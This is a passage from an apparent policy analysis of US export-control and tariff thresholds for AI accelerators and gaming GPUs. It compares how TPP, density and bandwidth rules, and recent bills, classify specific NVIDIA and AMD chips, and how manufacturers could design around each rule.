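A seller exporting a computer above the threshold to these countries had to notify the Commerce Department, but needed a license only if an agency objected within ten days or the buyer was military. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved exports of 4,092 such computers, and only 141 required a license. The license exception for the RTX 4090 works in much the same way, though the wait is longer.

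President Clinton had announced in July 1999 that the limit would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. Congress required a six-month wait before the increase took effect, so the Power Mac went on sale under the old limit. By 2002 the wait was about two months.

Sony's PlayStation 2 had a similar problem in Japan. Press reports in April 2000 said that the trade ministry had restricted exports of the console because its fast image processing could help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth of such equipment out of the country needed permission. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a person could take only one without permission. Sony still launched it in North America that October. The company could hardly have removed the fast image processing, because players were buying the console for its graphics. Matrix units are easier to limit, at least while games depend on them less than AI does.

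### Ordinary processors

Central processing units (CPUs), the main processors in computers, are approaching the TPP thresholds too. CSET examined over 900 AI chip products and found 13 Intel Xeon server CPUs that appeared to need the same notice to BIS as an RTX 4090 before export to China. Tesla's D1 chip, which CSET counts as a CPU, and three Tachyum CPUs might need a full license. CSET thinks BIS probably didn't intend to cover CPUs, since BIS's list of chips affected by the rule doesn't include any.

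The reason is that designers have added matrix units to CPUs so that servers can run AI models without a separate chip. CSET calculates a CPU's rate by multiplying its operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, which can each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With all cores active, its boost speed is 2.9 gigahertz:

2,048 × 64 × 2.9 billion ≈ 380 trillion operations per second

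380 × 8 ≈ 3,040

The CPU has about 1,500 mm² of silicon, so its performance density is about 2.0, which puts it in the less restricted category, 3A090.b. At its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990, so it falls outside both categories. According to CSET, BIS hasn't said which speed to use for CPUs. CSET uses the all-core boost speed where it is available.

CSET expects American companies to respond by selling versions with the matrix units disabled. That would cut the Xeon's score by a factor of eight, to about 380. Intel made a similar change to its 2021 desktop CPUs, turning off a feature first in the chips' low-level software and later permanently in the hardware.

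Consumer processors are much further from the thresholds. Microsoft requires Copilot+ laptops to have an AI unit that can do at least 40 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320. These processors would probably also qualify for the exemption for chips not meant for data centers, which server CPUs can't use.

### The gap between gaming cards and AI chips

Gaming cards are getting faster, but NVIDIA's best data center chips are improving much more quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the dense FP16 rate of NVIDIA's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. Each ratio in this table is the data center chip's value divided by the gaming card's.

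| Gaming card | Data center chip | TPP ratio | Memory bandwidth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | V100 (2017) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | A100 (2020) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | H100 (2022) | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 8.9 | 4.5 |

TPP jumps in the last row partly because NVIDIA lists unusually fast FP4 for Blackwell Ultra. But the gap also doubled between the last two rows, from 6 times to 12, in FP8 with 32-bit sums, which developers already use for training. Some of this increase comes from extra silicon, as NVIDIA now joins two large dies in one data center chip.

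The widening gap makes it easier to set a threshold between the best AI chips and the best gaming cards. It doesn't help separate gaming cards from the L4, L40S and H20, which remain as close to them as before. It also doesn't make gaming cards any less powerful in absolute terms.

### Ways to update a threshold

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to review its chip controls regularly, including the numerical limits, but it has left the limit of 4,800 in place. Keeping it fixed fits a change in US policy. Under the earlier "sliding scale approach", the US aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and it repeatedly raised the MTOPS limit. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had rejected that approach and wanted as large a lead as possible.

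A regulator could update the threshold by formula instead of deciding on each change. The table considers only TPP and applies three formulas to the hardware of 2025, each starting from a threshold of 4,800 in October 2022. It uses the RTX 3060, with a TPP of 815, to represent the best-selling gaming card in 2022, and the RTX 5060, with 1,228, to represent it in 2025.

| Method | Limit in 2025 | What it leaves free |
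|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold | 4,800 | The RTX 5080 and slower cards |
| 5.9 times the best-selling gaming card | 7,200 | All gaming cards, and the L40S |
| 30 percent of the best AI chip | 18,200 | All gaming cards, and the L40S, H100 and H200 |

A threshold set at a multiple of the best-selling card's TPP protects gamers, but it requires a reliable way to identify that card and depends on NVIDIA's prices and product range. In the RTX 30 series, the top card at launch had 2.8 times the TPP of the 60-class card. In each of the next two series, it had 5.5 times. A threshold of four times the 60-class card's TPP would have exempted the RTX 3090 but restricted the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090.

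The drawback is that unrestricted hardware keeps getting more powerful. If gaming cards keep improving at the pace they have since 2018, the top card will match the H100's TPP in about 2029. If training speed rises in proportion, about 5,000 of those cards could do the computation used to train GPT-4 in 100 days, compared with about 12,000 RTX 5090s. If the danger depends on the absolute amount of computing power someone has, a model that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when gaming cards can train it. McLoughlin and Fergusson give an older example of a capability that didn't go out of date. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, and by 2002 the export limit was almost 200 times that computer's performance.

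A threshold set at a fraction of the best AI chip's performance protects a country's relative lead. It suits an export rule meant to keep a rival behind, but it would have released the H100 from control within about three years. The January 2026 policy moves in this direction, since its TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review is about 35 percent of Blackwell Ultra's score. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change could reduce the performance gap between restricted and available chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios match a comparison of Blackwell Ultra, at a slightly lower score of 56,000, with the H20 before the change and the H200 after it.

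A frozen threshold best suits a rule about absolute danger, such as a cap on AI development. Its effect on gamers depends on where it is set. A limit of 4,800 already covers the RTX 5090, but at the same rate of growth, a single gaming card wouldn't reach the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft treaty until the early 2040s.

Even if the limit on each chip stays fixed, the total performance a buyer can get for a given budget can grow. TPP per dollar rose by 38 percent from the RTX 3070, which cost $499 at launch, to the RTX 5070, which cost $549, although both cards are far below the limit of 4,800. Training methods also improve, so the same hardware can produce better models each year. A regulator concerned with absolute danger might have to lower the limit over time, which would bring gaming cards that people already own under the rule.

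Periodic review can account for all of this, but the MTOPS reviews mostly followed the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the government hadn't clearly said which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. A review would work better if officials had to say which AI capabilities each limit is meant to prevent, and why a higher limit would still prevent them.

A schedule announced in advance would avoid a delay like the Power Mac's. BIS already has one for the transistor limit in its rules for chip factories. The RTX 5070's die, with 31.1 billion transistors, is over the present limit of 30 billion but will be under the 2027 limit. But a schedule relies on a forecast, and the last two generations of gaming cards improved at such different rates that a schedule based on the first would have set the limit far too high for the second.

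## Candidate rules tested on the same chips

Most real rules combine several limits, and their effect depends on how they combine them as well as on the numbers. The table tests each of nine complete rules separately on the eight chips, although the US government imposed the April 2025 bandwidth limits on top of 3A090. The density tiers are the four combinations of TPP and performance density in 3A090, and the marketing exemption is Note 2. The last row is a bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which would require licenses to sell AI chips to China and several other countries.

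| Rule | RTX 5090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 4070 Ti | L4 | L40S | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 | Caught | Caught | Free | Free | Caught | Free | Caught | Caught |
| Density tiers, no exemption | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Free | Caught | Caught |
| Density tiers, marketing exemption | Caught | Caught | Free | Caught | Caught | Free | Caught | Caught |
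| October 2022: TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Caught | Caught |
| April 2025 bandwidth limits | Caught | Free | Free | Free | Free | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| HBM or bandwidth above 2,000 GB/s | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| TPP of 4,800 and bandwidth above 2,000 GB/s | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Caught | Caught |
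| TPP of 4,800 or bandwidth above 2,000 GB/s | Caught | Caught | Free | Free | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Free | Free | Free | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Every rule catches the H100 and H200, so the choice between rules depends on the other six chips. Counting errors would be misleading, because missing the H20 is worse than missing the L4. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, so missing the H20 is a false negative even for a rule that is only about training. The L4, by contrast, is a poor choice for large training runs.

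### The cheapest escape from each rule

A TPP limit of 4,800 wrongly catches the RTX 5090 and 4090 and misses the L4 and H20. A card slightly above the limit can get under it with a small cut in performance, as the RTX 4090D did by giving up about 11 percent of the RTX 4090's arithmetic performance. An H100 would have to lose 70 percent of its arithmetic performance but could keep all its memory and links to other chips, which would make it similar to an H20 with twice the arithmetic performance.

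The density tiers catch that chip, but without an exemption they also catch all three gaming cards and miss only the H20. They leave a free zone shaped like a staircase:

| TPP | Free if density is |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any value |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Below 1.6 |

A designer can choose the step that suits the product. NVIDIA put the L2, with a TPP of 1,544, at the edge of the first step, and the L20 and H20 on the second. The third step is unattractive because it requires more than 1,500 mm² of silicon.

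With the marketing exemption, the false positives are the RTX 5090 and 4090, although an exporter can sell them to China after notifying BIS. The H20 is still a false negative. The exemption creates a second way to avoid the controls, by putting a fan on the card and selling it for workstations. This requires no cut in performance up to a TPP of 4,800, twice what a data center chip can practically have.

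The October 2022 rule has no false positives, but it misses the L4, L40S and H20. NVIDIA escaped it by slowing the A100's links, which lengthened a training step by about 3 percent in the earlier data-parallel example. An H100 with only a PCIe connection would also escape the rule, with no change to its arithmetic or memory.

The April 2025 limits catch the RTX 5090 and miss the L4 and L40S. On their own, they would be weak against training because they don't limit arithmetic. Suppose NVIDIA gave the H100's matrix units 1,399 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 300 of link bandwidth. The total of 1,699 is just under the combined limit of 1,700. The balance point would be

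990 trillion / 1.399 trillion ≈ 708 operations per byte

Large matrix multiplications do enough operations per byte that memory wouldn't limit the main work of training. The chip would generate text for a single user at only 42 percent of the H100's speed. The slower links would limit training more than the memory would, but developers can work around them, as they did with the H800.

A rule that covers chips with HBM or with memory bandwidth above 2,000 gigabytes per second has no false positives and the same two false negatives, the L4 and L40S. Designers could avoid the rule by using GDDR instead, and they have shown they will consider it. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) reported that, after the April limits, a card for China would switch from the planned HBM to GDDR7.

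The rule catches none of the gaming cards tested, but that may change. The RTX 5090 is about 10 percent under the limit. If its 16 memory chips ran at 32 billion bits per second on each wire instead of 28, its memory bandwidth would reach 2,048 gigabytes per second and the rule would catch it.

### Requiring every limit or any limit

The last two TPP rules in the table use the same numbers and differ in one word. Their errors follow directly from the errors of the single limits:

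| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 | RTX 5090, RTX 4090 | L4, H20 |
| Bandwidth above 2,000 GB/s | None | L4, L40S |
| Both limits exceeded | None | L4, L40S, H20 |
| Either limit exceeded | RTX 5090, RTX 4090 | L4 |

A rule that controls a chip only when both limits catch it exempts every gaming card that either limit would exempt, but it also misses every data center chip that either limit misses. A rule that controls a chip when at least one limit catches it misses only the data center chips that both limits miss, but it also catches every gaming card that either limit catches.

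The choice of rule also changes what a designer must give up to avoid the controls. An H100 would have to lose 70 percent of its TPP to get under the TPP limit, or 40 percent of its bandwidth to get under the bandwidth limit. If a chip is controlled only when it exceeds both limits, the designer can make whichever cut matters less to the intended customer. A company that trains models would prefer full arithmetic with GDDR, and one that runs them would prefer something like the H20. If exceeding either limit makes a chip controlled, the designer has to make both cuts, and the resulting chip is mediocre at both training and running models.

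In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote 3A090 to cover only chips that exceeded both the performance and link limits. In the same document, the entry for less sensitive chips required only 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth, which catches all eight chips here. A false positive does little harm under that entry because few destinations need a license. This seems like the right approach, because the case for requiring several limits is stronger when wrongly catching a card has worse consequences.

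A rule's wording can obscure whether a chip is restricted for reaching any one limit or only for reaching all of them. Under its January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security grants case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 *and* a bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Because a chip must meet both conditions to get this lenient treatment, it loses the treatment if it reaches either limit.

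A rule with "or" can exclude gaming cards if each limit is above the highest value among them. For example, a TPP of 10,000 or a bandwidth above 2,000 gigabytes per second would cover the H20, H100 and H200 but none of the three gaming cards. But a designer could then sell a data center chip just under both limits, with 63 percent of the H100's TPP and 60 percent of its bandwidth. The rule also wouldn't cover the L40S.

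### Pairs that the numbers can't separate

Some errors remain however a regulator combines the limits. Compare the L4 with the RTX 4090:

| Measure | L4 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1,936 | 5,285 |
| Performance density | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| 16-bit matrix rate, 32-bit sums | 121 | 165 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 300 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s |
| Link speed | 64 GB/s | 64 GB/s |

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, equals or beats the L4, a data center chip, on every listed metric. So any rule that catches chips for scoring higher on these metrics will catch the RTX 4090 if it catches the L4. Adding more limits of the same kind, or combining them differently, can't change this.

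A formula can get around the problem by treating a higher value on one metric as a reason to exempt a chip. Memory divided by TPP is one such formula. A threshold of 5 gigabytes per 1,000 points of TPP sorts all eight chips correctly, with the RTX 5090 at 4.8 and the H100 at 5.05. But it's a bad rule, because it would control the RTX 5070 Ti, which has 16 gigabytes and a score of 5.7, and exempt Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 gigabytes and a score of 4.8. A designer could even comply by making a chip faster, since a higher TPP lowers the score. With only eight chips, it isn't hard to find a formula that fits them by chance.

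The RTX 4090 and L40S are a harder case than the L4 because the L40S is more useful for training. Without the bill's broad exemption, each of the eight rules discussed above treats the two products the same way. After the October 2023 rule, NVIDIA's securities filing listed both among the controlled products, as quoted in TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* (2023).

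A TPP limit of 5,500 would separate the L40S, which scores 5,864, from the RTX 4090, which scores 5,285. NVIDIA could get the L40S under that limit by disabling 9 of its 142 streaming multiprocessors, or about 6 percent. The rate for 16-bit operations with 32-bit sums gives a wider gap, but mostly in rated rather than actual performance.

That leaves memory, physical form and marketing. A 40-gigabyte memory limit would separate the two cards as sold, but workshops can change a gaming card's memory and cooler. Marketing is the only one of the three that a buyer can't change by modifying the card, though the seller can change it.

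A regulator may not gain much by separating the L40S from the RTX 4090D. In the LLMQ tests, an L40S trained 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as an RTX 4090 in 16 bits. Even allowing for the RTX 4090D's slower arithmetic, two of those exempt cards should do at least the work of one restricted L40S, as long as the software can work within their smaller memories. Restricting only the L40S makes training less convenient, but it doesn't keep that amount of computing power from a determined buyer.

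The newer generation has the same problem. heise online's *Cat and mouse* describes the RTX Pro 6000, which comes in workstation and server versions, as a professional sister model of the RTX 5090. The April 2025 limits cover both the RTX 5090 and the server version of the RTX Pro 6000. Memory separates these two cards more clearly, as the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and the RTX Pro 6000 has 96.

### Every limit plus an exemption

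The AI OVERWATCH Act is the only rule in the table with no errors. It catches a chip that meets any one of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2
- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two combined

Without an exemption, these conditions would cover all eight chips. The bill exempts every product that isn't designed or marketed for data centers, and only this exemption separates gaming cards from data center chips. The numerical conditions serve to exclude weak data center chips.

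The bandwidth figures match those that Intel reportedly gave its Chinese clients in April 2025. They also appear in the Senate Banking Committee's *GAIN AI bill text*, which makes the press reports of those limits more credible.

The bill's exemption is broader than Note 2, which stops at a TPP of 4,800, because it covers workstation cards of any speed. The bill also doesn't define a data center. Companies would therefore gain more by relabeling chips to qualify for the exemption. The RTX 5090 and the fast workstation cards would still fall under 3A090, because the bill adds a license requirement without repealing the existing entry.

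A data center chip can also still fall outside the controls because of its specifications. The L20 meets none of the four conditions, and its 48 gigabytes of memory don't count toward any of them.

The bill defines a stricter class of "restricted" chips, partly by date. The class includes any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meets one of the first three conditions. Older chips qualify only if they reach a TPP of 21,000, or a density of 21 with a TPP of at least 1,600. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Brian Mast, uses the same definitions and would require officials to deny every license for restricted chips. The H100 and H200, with a density of 19.4, would stay eligible for a license.

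A date cutoff is harder to design around than a threshold, because any new chip will launch after it. But the list for new chips has no bandwidth condition, so a successor to the H20 with a TPP just under 2,400, a density under 3.2 and even faster memory would need a license but wouldn't face automatic denial.

### Bands that identify a product

All the rules so far rank chips, so that a faster one is at least as likely to be caught. The US tariff on AI chips works differently. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes a 25 percent duty, from January 15, 2026, on chips inside either of two narrow bands and on products that contain them:

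| Band | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s |
| Second | Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s |

The proclamation doesn't name any product, but the accompanying fact sheet names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The bands fit those two chips closely and leave out both slower and faster ones:

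| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | None |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | First |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 GB/s | None |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s | Second |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 8,000 GB/s | None |

The second band is so narrow that rounding can move a chip into or out of it. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the MI325X's FP16 rate as 1,300 trillion operations per second. That makes its TPP exactly 20,800, which is outside the band. AMD's more precise figure of 1,307.4 trillion puts it inside.

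The first band also helps with an old ambiguity. The tariff copies the 3A090 definition of TPP, including the instruction to add up all processing units. If that meant adding the shaders to the matrix units, the H200 would score

15,832 + 67 × 32 = 17,976

and escape the tariff that the government wrote for it. Officials evidently don't count the shaders on top of the matrix units.

These chips were singled out because of the export policy of the same week. The January rule allows case-by-case licenses for China only if an American laboratory tests the chips in the United States, so chips made abroad must first pass through US customs. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) explains that this gives the government a way to collect 25 percent on each covered sale. Importers can often recover a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules out such refunds.

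The White House exempts imports for many uses within the United States, including gaming, workstations and large data centers. The gaming exemption does not affect current graphics cards. The RTX 5090 has less than half the TPP and about 40 percent of the bandwidth needed to enter the first band.

Unlike Note 2, the proclamation defines a data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. This definition would be useless in Note 2, because the 12,000 RTX 5090s that could train a model like GPT-4 in 100 days draw only about 7 megawatts before cooling.

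A chipmaker could normally escape such a band easily by changing a chip slightly. NVIDIA could avoid the duty by slowing the H200's memory by 6 percent, or by speeding it up by a little over 4 percent, which would also make the chip better. The bands work because the export rule makes such changes difficult for sales to China. It requires the product to have been on sale in the United States already when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications.

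A regulator could write a similar band for the L40S, such as a TPP between 5,800 and 5,900 with a bandwidth between 850 and 880 gigabytes per second. This band would cover the L40S and exclude every gaming card in the table, which no ranking by TPP and bandwidth can do. But NVIDIA could move the chip out of the band by disabling two of its 142 blocks, and the regulator would need a new band for each new product.
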